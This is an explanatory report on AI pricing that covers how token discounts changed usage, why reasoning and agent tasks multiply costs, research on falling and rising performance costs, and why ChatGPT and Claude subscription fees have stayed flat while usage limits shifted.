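A large temporary discount shows more clearly how quickly use can grow. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports what happened when the company sold two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, at half price from July 27 to August 14. OpenAI also cut its list prices on July 30, so for most of the period Luna cost 90% less than before and Terra 60% less. Average daily token use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which launched on the same day as the other two but stayed at full price, rose only 11%.

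After the price cuts, customers spent roughly 1.4 times as much as before on Luna and 2.2 times as much on Terra, which correspond to elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9. But each elasticity again covers a single product, and customers may have offset the extra spending by buying fewer tokens from other companies.

OpenRouter says that about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from OpenAI's competitors. This doesn't mean that most of the growth came from switching, because shares must add up to 100%. Growth in Luna's use would lower every other model's share even if their use stayed the same. Use of most other companies' models rose during the discount, although use of Anthropic's fell. Some customers probably left Anthropic, and some of Luna's growth was probably new demand, but market shares can't show how much of each there was.

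When the discount ended on August 15, the effective prices of Terra and Luna doubled. Yet over the next six days, customers used an average of 38% more tokens per day on the two models than during the discount, which is harder to explain by price alone. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models kept using them, so a few large accounts must have grown a lot. Perhaps these customers tested the models during the discount and then moved a large amount of work to them. If so, a price cut can increase usage weeks later, and the increase can continue after the cut ends. A study of daily price changes would miss this effect.

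### Does cheaper AI cause higher spending?

Prices have fallen while spending has risen. *Jevons or Bust*, from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reports that OpenRouter's price per token fell to about a third of its February level while token use grew fivefold. Spending therefore rose by about 67%. The firm, which profits if demand for AI keeps growing, says that the picture is incomplete and that looking at a chart doesn't establish a correlation.

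Lower token prices could explain only part of the growth in spending by Ramp's customers. Between January 2025 and April 2026, their spending rose sixfold while the average price they paid per token fell about 46%. With an elasticity of 1.1, the lower price would have roughly doubled their use and raised their spending by 6%. The elasticity would have to be about 4 to explain the whole increase, far above any of the estimates.

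However, the price per token may be the wrong price to use, because a firm that moves to a better model at the same price per token gets more for its money. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of a fixed level of performance fell about 25-fold over those 15 months. If that is the price that matters, an elasticity of about 1.6 would explain a sixfold rise in spending. An elasticity that high is possible over more than a year, but the calculation assumes that nothing else increased demand.

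AI use grew partly because models became able to do work that no model could do before at any price, and because some managers told their staff to use as many tokens as possible. Demirer and colleagues found that total token use on OpenRouter rarely jumped when a major model came out. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which was heavily subsidised as well as new. The steady growth between releases suggests that people were gradually finding more uses for AI, whatever the latest model cost.

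Demand can also push prices up. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon saying in 2026 that they lacked the capacity to serve all their customers, and points to rising prices for flagship models at Anthropic and Google. When capacity is short, a surge in demand raises both use and prices, so a simple comparison of the two would hide the effect of price on use.

The discounts of summer 2026 support the claim that a steep price cut can greatly increase use of a model and that some of the new use lasts. This is weaker than the claim in Rogelberg's headline that companies are spending more "as a result" of cheaper tokens. Cheaper AI has probably added to companies' spending over the past two years by making more tasks worth trying. But a fall in the price per token explains little of the increase by itself. Much of the rest probably came from better models and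 pressure to use them, which could have raised spending even at constant prices.

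## How much do reasoning and agents add to the cost of a task?

Reasoning can make an answer tens of times more expensive, and an agent's task can cost over a hundred times as much as a short reply at the same list prices. With GPT-6.2 Astra, answering a question briefly might cost about a cent, and answering it at high reasoning effort about 40 cents. A 30-step agent task might cost $1.58 with caching and nearly $10 without. Agents use so many tokens mainly because they keep rereading their own work.

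### Why an agent's tokens pile up

A model retains nothing between requests, so the software that runs an agent has to keep a record of the work. At each step, the model reads the record, reasons about what to do and writes an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. It then sends the whole record back to the model for the next step, and the provider charges for all of it as input.

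If the first request contains S tokens and each step adds g tokens to the record, the total input over n steps is

total input = n × S + g × n × (n − 1) / 2

When an agent rereads its full history at each step, the total number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose it starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each step adds 2,000. Over 30 steps, it reads 1.17 million tokens, although only 68,000 of them are new. Over 60 steps, it reads 4.14 million, about 3.5 times as many.

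Caching makes this repeated text much cheaper, though it doesn't reduce the repetition. For GPT-6.2 Astra, cached input costs a twentieth as much as new input.

### One question and one agent task

This example uses assumed token counts and GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, which are $8 per million new input tokens, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. The question is 500 tokens long and the visible answer is 200. At high effort, the model also writes 10,000 reasoning tokens, well within the range that OpenAI gives for a single request. Each step of the agent described above adds 2,000 tokens to its record. The model writes 500 of them, including its reasoning, and the tool returns the other 1,500.

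| Task | New input tokens | Cached input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 0 | 200 | $0.012 | $17.14 |
| Same question, high effort | 500 | 0 | 10,200 | $0.41 | $38.50 |
| 30-step agent, no caching | 1,170,000 | 0 | 15,000 | $9.96 | $8.41 |
| 30-step agent, with caching | 68,000 | 1,102,000 | 15,000 | $1.58 | $1.34 |

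Caching cuts the cost of the agent task by 84%. The task then has by far the lowest average price per token, but it still costs 132 times as much as the short answer.

Caching can save less in practice. For GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, OpenAI charged 25% extra for new input stored in the cache, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The same surcharge would raise the cost of the cached agent task to $1.72. Caches also expire. A price table in Franzen's report shows that Anthropic sells storage for five minutes or an hour, so if an agent waits longer for a person's approval, the customer may have to pay for the agent's whole record again.

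Higher reasoning effort adds to an agent's cost because the model writes more at each step, and it adds more if the model later rereads what it wrote. If the agent wrote 2,000 tokens per step instead of 500, and all of them stayed in the record, the cached task would cost $3.98, or 2.5 times as much.

The cost of running several agents in parallel depends on how they share the work. Five agents that each attempt the whole job cost five times as much as one, or $7.92. If they divide the job into five parts of six steps each, the total is about $1.54. That is slightly less than the cost of one agent doing the whole job, because each agent rereads only its own short record. Real projects rarely divide so neatly, and any messages between the agents add tokens.

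Failed attempts and checks also raise the cost of a task. Suppose a second model call checks each attempt by reading the final record of 70,000 tokens, without a cache discount, and writing 2,000 tokens about it. The check costs 64 cents, which brings each attempt to $2.22. If half of all attempts fail and the agent starts again each time, each success costs $4.45 on average, almost three times as much as a single unchecked attempt.

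### What tests have measured

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for that model at five effort settings. The token counts are totals for the whole Intelligence Index.

| Effort | Score | Output tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium (the default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
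| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Going from low to medium effort took 77% more output tokens and raised the score by nine points. Going from medium to max took three times as many tokens but added only five points. A user who always chooses the highest setting therefore pays a lot for a small gain, although five points may matter for work the model would otherwise fail.

In September, on an earlier version of the index, the cost per task ranged from 82 cents at low effort to $3.26 at max effort. At max effort, the model produced about 27,000 output tokens per task, which cost $1.35 at OpenAI's price at the time of $50 per million. Input must account for most of the other $1.91, so input probably cost more than output even at max effort.

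Two models with the same list prices can cost very different amounts per task. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same input and output prices and the same score, but Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000 output tokens per task and cost $7.63, more than twice as much as Astra.

The number of steps also varies by model. Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 24 turns per task on a set of tasks from 44 occupations, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. For the agent in the worked example, 60 steps would require 5.2 times as much input as 24. Fewer steps aren't always better, since Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks.

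New models don't consistently use more tokens than the ones they replace. Three releases from the late summer of 2026 show how differently price, token use and cost per task can move:

| New model | Compared with | Price change | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 75% less for cached input | Up 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 150% more for all tokens | Up about 60% |
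| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | 50% less for cached input | Down 31% |

The Fable figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026), which quotes Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1's cost per task was higher than Fable 5's while its prices were the same or lower, so it must have used considerably more tokens. Astra's cost per task rose much less than its price, so its price-weighted token use must have fallen by about a third.

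Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 10–30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, at the same output price, yet cost 72 cents per task instead of $1.05. The saving must have come from input, through cheaper cached text, less rereading or both. Output tokens alone are therefore a poor guide to an agent's cost. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, but a customer would also need to know how much input the models process to estimate the cost.

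### More tokens for the same task, or larger tasks?

Artificial Analysis's figure for the cost of GPT-6 Astra at max effort rose from $3.26 per task in September to $6.24 by late autumn, although the model, effort setting and list prices stayed the same. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) had changed its tests, adding a set of real programming jobs and 70 research tasks that agents carry out on a computer, and removing three older tests. The model probably costs no more than before for any given task, but the average task is now larger.

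A user's bill can rise because the user asks for larger tasks. A programmer who used to ask for a single function may now ask an agent for a complete feature, which takes far more tokens even if the model has become more efficient at writing functions. Tokens per user also rise when a model uses more tokens for the same request, so counting them can't separate the two causes. Zhu's attempt to track the price of a completed task was inconclusive.

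Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the AI's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. If a job that takes a person one hour costs $1 with AI and an eight-hour job costs $8, the cost rises only because there is more work. If the eight-hour job costs $40 instead, each hour's worth of work costs five times as much as in the one-hour job. The post suggests that progress in 2025 came mostly from models completing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost. Its graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it.

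Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, tried to measure this hourly cost in December 2025. He used a chart from METR, a research group that measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length:

hourly cost = cost of reaching the horizon / length of the horizon

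At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, while a human software engineer cost about $120. The hourly cost rose sharply near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer task therefore cost about 25 times as much, though it was less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

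Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he lists several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an older and possibly more expensive model. The method may also overstate the hourly cost, because a model's horizon rises partly when it completes tasks longer than the horizon, and the budget also covers those tasks. The evidence that agents become expensive near the limit of their ability is stronger than the evidence that agents in general cost more each year for the same amount of work.

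### The best models cost more while old performance gets cheaper

The fullest study of both trends is *The Price of Progress*, which four MIT researchers published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used in Epoch AI's benchmark tests. They took the prices from archived Artificial Analysis pages covering April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider of each model.

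The tests were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. For each test, the researchers fitted the regression

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × log(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t + error

Here s is the model's score, from 0 to 1, and t is time. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the cost falls at a fixed score. The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, because a buyer who cared only about score and cost would have no reason to choose it.

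The cost of a given level of performance fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on AIME (5.3 to 25.9). It fell 4.7-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, but that estimate comes from 13 data points, and its interval ranges from an increase in cost to a 32-fold fall. The paper summarizes the rate as five- to tenfold a year. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI's later work also found that costs fell fastest for the highest scores.

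To find out why costs fell, the researchers analyzed open-weight models separately, because competition between hosts should keep prices for these models close to the cost of running them. The trend for open models leaves out most of the effect of shrinking profit margins. The researchers divided this trend by the improvement in hardware, which they assumed cut costs by 30% a year, to estimate the effect of better algorithms. The competition figures below come from dividing the trend for all models by the trend for open ones.

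| Yearly fall in cost due to | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three, multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Algorithms make the largest contribution on both tests. Here the term also covers better training data and smaller models that learn from the output of larger ones. The estimate for algorithms is whatever remains after accounting for hardware and competition, so it includes any error in those two estimates. The split between algorithms and competition is especially uncertain, because the 90% intervals for the open-model trends run from about twofold to tenfold or more. Hardware at the assumed rate explains only a small part of the fall.

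Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The paper explains that if each unit of computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the best result costs ten times more. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

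The exact rate of increase is uncertain because only five to seven models held the record on each test, but the general direction has more support. With cost held constant, scores in the main sample improved about half as fast as normal on GPQA Diamond, so much of the progress on that test came with higher spending. On the other two tests, progress was only 15–20% slower. Buyers who always want the best model may therefore pay a lot more for gains on some kinds of work and little more on others.

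### Is the cost of reasoning here to stay?

Before his work on hourly costs, Ord had argued that reasoning creates a cost that AI companies can't spread over more users. His argument concerns the two parts of what an answer costs to provide:

average cost per answer = F / N + c

A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for computing every time the model answers. With more customers, it can spread the training cost over more answers. Improving a popular model through training can therefore add little to the cost of each answer, while longer reasoning adds to the cost every time it is used.

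Companies train reasoning models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) estimated how much better a reasoning model did with the same number of tokens, and how much more it gained by reasoning for longer. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with an earlier Claude model that he assumed was its starting point.

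| Test | Gain with the same number of tokens | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. These results cover only one pair of models from one company. Ord also notes that the AIME share partly results from fitting a straight line to scores that can't exceed 100%. Even so, longer reasoning accounts for most of the gain on all three tests.

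Later that month, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL training would be a poor substitute for longer reasoning. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1. When o1 used 100 times as much computing power to answer, its score on a mathematics test rose from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL training raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, training would need 10,000 times as much computing power to match the full gain from longer reasoning. Companies had been able to expand RL cheaply because they started with so little of it. Ord expected that to end soon, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to turn more computing power into better results.

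Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models produce longer outputs, and that the first users of a new ability pay a high price for each use. But he expects the cost, c, to fall quickly afterwards because smaller models learn to match larger ones, software and chips improve, and developers train models to reason more concisely.

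In Denain's main example, FrontierMath, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed only about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, the bottom of Denain's rough range of five- to tenfold. A job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later at the tenfold rate, or $2,000 at the fivefold rate.

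Ord and Denain largely address different questions. Ord looks at new models and asks what happens to the cost of an ability when more people use it, while Denain asks what happens to the cost of the same ability over time. A company that needs a particular job done can wait for the cost to fall, as Denain describes, but one that moves to the best model each year keeps paying the high initial cost that worries Ord. The MIT results fit both accounts, since the cost of a fixed score fell while the cost of the best score rose.

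The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a similar pattern in tokens. Newer models score higher with any given number of tokens, and they can also make good use of more tokens. A user can therefore repeat last year's task with fewer tokens than before, but has reason to buy more when seeking the best possible answer.

Denain also gives reasons why costs might start to fall more slowly. Very small models may never become capable agents, however well developers train them. Small models that learn from larger ones also seem more brittle, and they do unusually well on benchmarks, so the cost of doing real work may be falling more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

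Denain and Ord disagree directly about training. Denain considers the evidence for Ord's figure of 10,000 thin, because it comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. He also cites a much smaller-scale study in which one RL method improved scores more than twice as fast as another for the same proportional increase in computing power. If a better method doubled the slope that Ord measured, matching the gain from longer reasoning would take two tenfold increases in training computing power instead of four, or 100 times as much instead of 10,000. Companies could then get more of their improvement from training, which they pay for once, and less from reasoning tokens, which customers pay for with every answer.

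## Why might a ChatGPT or Claude plan not get cheaper?

Customers who pay by the token save money as soon as a provider cuts its token prices, but subscribers pay the same fee whatever their answers cost to produce. ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since OpenAI launched it in February 2023, and Claude Pro has cost $20 a month since September 2023.

### What a provider can do with a saving

Part of a subscription fee pays for the computing that the subscriber uses. The rest goes towards research, staff, people on free plans and any profit:

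fee = cost of computing used + other costs + profit

Suppose the average subscriber to a $20 plan does 100 tasks a month, which cost the provider $10 (these figures are invented). The cost of each task then halves. The provider can respond in several ways:

| What the provider does | Fee | Tasks | Computing cost | Left for other costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cost falls | $20 | 100 | $10 | $10 |
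| Keeps the saving | $20 | 100 | $5 | $15 |
| Doubles the allowance, and subscribers use all of it | $20 | 200 | $10 | $10 |
| Offers a better model that costs twice as much to run | $20 | 100, done better | $10 | $10 |
| Lowers the fee | $15 | 100 | $5 | $10 |

A larger allowance or a better model is worth something to subscribers, but only a lower fee reduces their bill.

A 13-fold fall in the cost of computing would cut the fee by much less, even if the provider passed on the whole saving. In this example, the computing would cost 77 cents instead of $10, so the fee would fall 46%, from $20 to $10.77.

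### The plans on sale

OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists the Pro fees, and its *What is ChatGPT Plus?* lists the Plus fee. The Go and Business fees below come from *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing* by CostBench, a price tracker that checked them in October 2026. Most of the limits apply to two agents, Codex for programming and ChatGPT Work for longer office tasks, which share an allowance.

| ChatGPT plan | Monthly fee | Models | Usage limits | Paid extra use |
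|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna (September) | Limited messages | Depends on the account |
| Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna (September) | More messages than Free | Depends on the account |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex | Five-hour and weekly limits | Credits |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Also GPT-6 Pro in chat | More than Plus | Credits |
| Pro 200 | $200 | As Pro 100 | More than Pro 100 | Credits |
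| Pro 500 | $500 | As Pro 100, with the fastest service | Highest of the three Pro plans | Credits |
| Business Standard | $25 ($20 if billed annually) | Includes GPT-6 Pro | Allowance for each seat | Shared company credits |
| Business Premium | $125 ($100 if billed annually) | Includes GPT-6 Pro | Larger allowance for each seat | Shared company credits |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Depends on the company's settings | Depends on the contract | Some contracts charge by the token |

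The Luna entries come from Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* explains which plans include GPT-6 Pro, a chat option powered by Astra.

Anthropic lists its fees in articles such as *What is the Max plan?* and *What is the Team plan?*. The Enterprise seat fee and the annual rate for Pro come from ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, an August capture of Anthropic's pricing page.

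| Claude plan | Monthly fee | Models | Usage limits | Paid extra use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Sonnet, Haiku | Limited | None |
| Pro | $20 ($17 if billed annually) | Opus, Sonnet, Haiku | Five-hour and weekly limits | Credits, also needed for Fable |
| Max | $100 | Also Fable, for up to half the weekly limit | 5 times Pro | Credits |
| Ultra | $200 | As Max | 10 times Pro each week, with no five-hour limit for verified accounts | Credits |
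| Team Standard | $25 ($20 if billed annually) | Opus, Sonnet, Haiku | 1.25 times Pro per session, plus a weekly limit | Credits |
| Team Premium | $125 ($100 if billed annually) | Also Fable, for up to half the weekly limit | 6.25 times Pro per session, plus a weekly limit | Credits |
| Enterprise | $20 per seat | All | No included use | Every token, at API rates |

Anthropic doesn't give individuals a bulk discount on ordinary use. Max costs five times as much as Pro for five times the usage, and Ultra costs ten times as much for ten times the weekly usage.

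Since October, though, the two larger plans, but not Pro, have included API credits equal to the fee, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. A developer who already spends $100 a month on the API could therefore take the Max plan at no extra cost. The credits expire at the end of each billing cycle and don't cover interactive use of Claude Code, so other subscribers may get nothing from them.

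### Which fees have changed

| Plan | Earlier monthly fee | Fee in late 2026 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 (February 2023) | $20 | None | −11% |
| Claude Pro | $20 (September 2023) | $20 | None | −9% |
| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 (December 2024) | $200 | None | −6% |
| Claude Max and Ultra | $100 and $200 (April 2025) | $100 and $200 | None | −5% |
| ChatGPT Business Standard | $30 (March 2026) | $25 | −17% | −18% |
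| Claude Team Standard | $30 (listed in April 2026) | $25 | −17% | −18% |
| Claude Team Premium | $150 (listed in April 2026) | $125 | −17% | −18% |

The last column assumes 3% annual inflation, close to the recent American rate. On that assumption, $20 today buys what $17.86 bought when Plus was new. The fee has fallen slightly in real terms, but by less over nearly four years than the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls in a typical month.

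None of these fees rose, and the business fees fell. SubChoice's *ChatGPT Business* recorded the earlier OpenAI fee, and IntuitionLabs (2025) listed the earlier Anthropic fees in a guide revised in April 2026. A team of 50 on standard seats now pays $250 a month less than at the old monthly rate.

For individuals, the companies mostly added tiers. In December 2024, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month, ten times the price of Plus, with unlimited access to its most powerful models (Fortune, 2024). It later offered a paid plan called Go for $8. In April 2026, OpenAI added a $100 plan between Plus and Pro after heavy users complained that $200 was too much, according to Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users*. The $500 plan followed in September.

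The cheapest paid ChatGPT plan, Go, costs 60% less than the cheapest paid plan did in 2023, while the most expensive plan costs 25 times as much as Go. OpenAI also announced plans to test ads in Go and the free plan, saying that they would help keep prices affordable.

### Allowances change more often than fees

OpenAI repeatedly changed its usage limits in the second half of 2026 without changing the fees for its existing Plus and Pro plans. After releasing GPT-5.6 in July, it removed the five-hour limits on Work and Codex, then restored them for Plus on August 25. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of Codex and ChatGPT, said the restored limits would help the company manage its computing capacity and keep weekly usage generous (Gangwar, 2026, *Bad news*). A provider needs enough chips for its busiest hours, and a five-hour limit reduces peak demand by making people spread out their work.

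Constantin (2026) reports in *'A new renaissance of creativity'* that OpenAI said in September it would halve the usage included in Pro 200 from October 30. OpenAI wrote in an October version of *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* that the lower allowance was "to reflect our increasingly efficient models". The fee would stay at $200. If a more efficient model used half as much of the allowance per task, subscribers could do as much work as before, and OpenAI would keep the saving.

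After subscribers objected, OpenAI dropped the cut on October 30 and announced that it was doubling usage on all its Pro plans and Business Premium, according to McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. But Pro 200 subscribers who still had the original allowance just kept it, as OpenAI explains, and Plus usage didn't change. In June, OpenAI had described the $100 Pro plan's allowance as five times that of Plus. If that was still true before the doubling, the $100 plan now offers ten times the usage of Plus for five times the fee.

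Limits then became tighter for many subscribers. In November, OpenAI began testing a shared allowance for chat and Work with some Pro subscribers, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*. On December 1, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported that Plus, Pro and Business plans now had a single allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, and that people using GPT-6.2 could reach their limits up to 40% faster.

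If each task counts for 1.4 times as much against the allowance, the allowance covers 29% less work. For a Plus subscriber who uses all of it, that is like raising the fee from $20 to $28, but a subscriber who uses only a tenth of it loses nothing.

In October, Anthropic also removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its $200 plan and renamed the plan from Max 20x to Ultra, but kept the fee and weekly allowance the same, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*. The $200 plan offered 20 times Pro's usage in April 2025, according to Anthropic's *How much does the Max plan cost?*, while Ultra offers 10 times Pro's weekly usage. The lower multiple isn't necessarily a cut, because Pro's allowance may have grown since then.

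Token price cuts don't always reach subscribers. OpenAI's promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol applied to customers billed in dollars for their tokens. OpenAI did not change the usage included in its plans or the five-hour and weekly limits.

### A light and a heavy subscriber

Two people subscribe to Claude Pro for $20 a month, and both use Claude Sonnet 5.5. NoCode MBA's *Claude Pricing 2026* lists the model's API prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. This example assumes cached input costs 10 cents per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal input price.

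The light subscriber asks two questions a day, each with 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The heavy subscriber gives Claude ten agent tasks on each of 20 working days. Each task has 30 steps and uses 68,000 new input tokens, 1.1 million cached input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The example holds only if the plan's limits allow this much work.

| | Light subscriber | Heavy subscriber |
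|---|---|---|
| Use in a month | 60 questions | 200 agent tasks |
| API price of each question or task | $0.008 | $0.396 |
| API value of the month's use | $0.48 | $79.24 |
| Fee | $20.00 | $20.00 |

The light subscriber pays about 42 times the API value of the service, and the heavy subscriber pays a quarter of it.

That doesn't mean Anthropic loses $59.24 on the heavy subscriber. List prices include whatever margin the provider makes, so the cost of the computing may be much lower. The result depends on how much lower:

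| Provider's cost as a share of list price | Cost of the heavy subscriber | Gain or loss on the heavy subscriber | Light subscribers needed to cover the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $79.24 | −$59.24 | 4 |
| 50% | $39.62 | −$19.62 | 1 |
| 25% | $19.81 | +$0.19 | None |

If computing costs the provider half the list price, one light subscriber pays for the loss on one heavy subscriber. At a quarter of the list price, each subscriber's fee covers the cost of the computing they use.

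In *I don't really get ULTRA Plan*, a 2025 discussion on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a Claude Max user was confident that their work would cost more than $200 a month through the API. The user also thought the provider probably made money on average, which is possible if enough other subscribers use much less.

The example also shows why cheaper computing can do little to lower the light subscriber's bill. If Anthropic's costs are no higher than its list prices, answering that person's questions costs the company at most 48 cents a month, so even free computing wouldn't justify cutting the fee by more than 48 cents. The other $19.52 depends on what the company wants to fund and what subscribers are willing to pay.

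A flat fee is hard to sustain without limits because an extra task costs the subscriber nothing. Heavy users have a strong reason to subscribe, while light users may decide that a free plan is enough. If the light users leave, fewer people remain to cover the cost of the heavy users. Agents make this worse because they let one person start far more work than anyone could by typing into a chat window.

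A usage limit caps how much one subscriber can cost the provider. Subscribers can go past the limit by buying credits, which OpenAI sells for Codex, Work and several office tools. On ChatGPT Business, an employee who uses up their seat's allowance can then draw on the company's shared credits, according to OpenAI.

### The move to metered billing

Large companies can have the heaviest users, and Anthropic no longer sells them new plans that include usage. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the Enterprise seat fee covers only access to Claude, and the customer pays separately for every token at standard API rates. Some customers on older contracts still pay a flat fee that includes a usage allowance, but Anthropic will move them to metered billing when they renew.

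The change can look like a price cut. Runbear, which sells AI software to businesses, reports that until late 2025, Enterprise seats cost more but came with discounted tokens. A company that compares only the seat fees will think it is saving money, even though its total bill may go up.

An Enterprise customer would pay $20.48 a month for a user like the light subscriber in the example and $99.24 for one like the heavy subscriber. A company with 90 light users and 10 heavy ones would pay about $2,836 a month. Nearly 30% of that would be for usage, almost all of it by the heavy users.

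Managers can set a spending limit for the whole company or for one person. Companies that buy Enterprise online prepay for shared credits, so a few heavy users can use up the credits and leave none for their colleagues until somebody buys more. Customers who buy through a salesperson receive a monthly invoice instead, and their bill can keep growing unless they set a limit.

Customers who pay by usage benefit immediately from lower list prices. If Anthropic halved Sonnet's prices, the company's bill for the heavy user would fall from $99.24 to $59.62, but the same person on Claude Pro would still pay $20.

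OpenAI has moved in the same direction with Enterprise contracts that charge by the token. In June 2026, it also offered businesses Codex seats with no fixed fee, so a seat costs nothing in a month when the employee doesn't use it.

### What keeps fees up

One reason is a shortage of **computing capacity**. A lower fee attracts more subscribers, who need computing power that the provider may not have. A provider that is short of chips would rather tighten its usage limits than cut its fee, because tighter limits reduce demand at the busiest times without giving up revenue. Anthropic says it may add further limits to manage capacity, and OpenAI says the limits on Plus may vary with conditions on its systems. The cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026, so capacity became more expensive even as models used it more efficiently.

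Providers also have to pay to develop **new models**. The money has to come from investors or from what customers pay beyond the cost of producing their own answers. A company that cut its subscription price every time its answers became cheaper to produce would have less to spend on its next model, and could lose subscribers to a rival with a better one.

Both companies are also making losses. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 3.3% of its $17.0 billion in revenue. It had made an operating profit in the previous quarter, and it mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term computing contracts. Rijo reports that these contracts were worth $5 billion. If that full amount fell within the quarter, contracts about 11% cheaper would have avoided the loss.

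OpenAI's position is much weaker. The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the same quarter. The costs included in that measure were therefore about $20.9 billion, or more than $2 for every dollar of revenue, which leaves OpenAI little room to make its plans cheaper. The two losses are hard to compare because companies choose what to leave out of an adjusted figure.

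These losses don't show that subscriptions lose money, because they also include the cost of training models, running free plans and serving API customers.

Losses can't fully explain subscription fees, because a profitable company would also charge $20 a month if that brought in the most money. For the fee to fall, a rival usually has to offer something similar for less. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge individuals $20, $100 and $200, and they also charge the same fees as each other for business seats. The matching fees could mean that competition is stopping either company from charging more, or that both have found that neither needs to undercut the other.

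### Could fees still fall?

Business plans are the best evidence that ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions could get cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut the price of a standard business seat from $30 to $25. Businesses buy many seats at once and can compare offers, so a difference of a few dollars per seat matters more to them than to one person. The cuts came while providers were short of computing power, which suggests that competition can sometimes outweigh the pressures that keep prices up.

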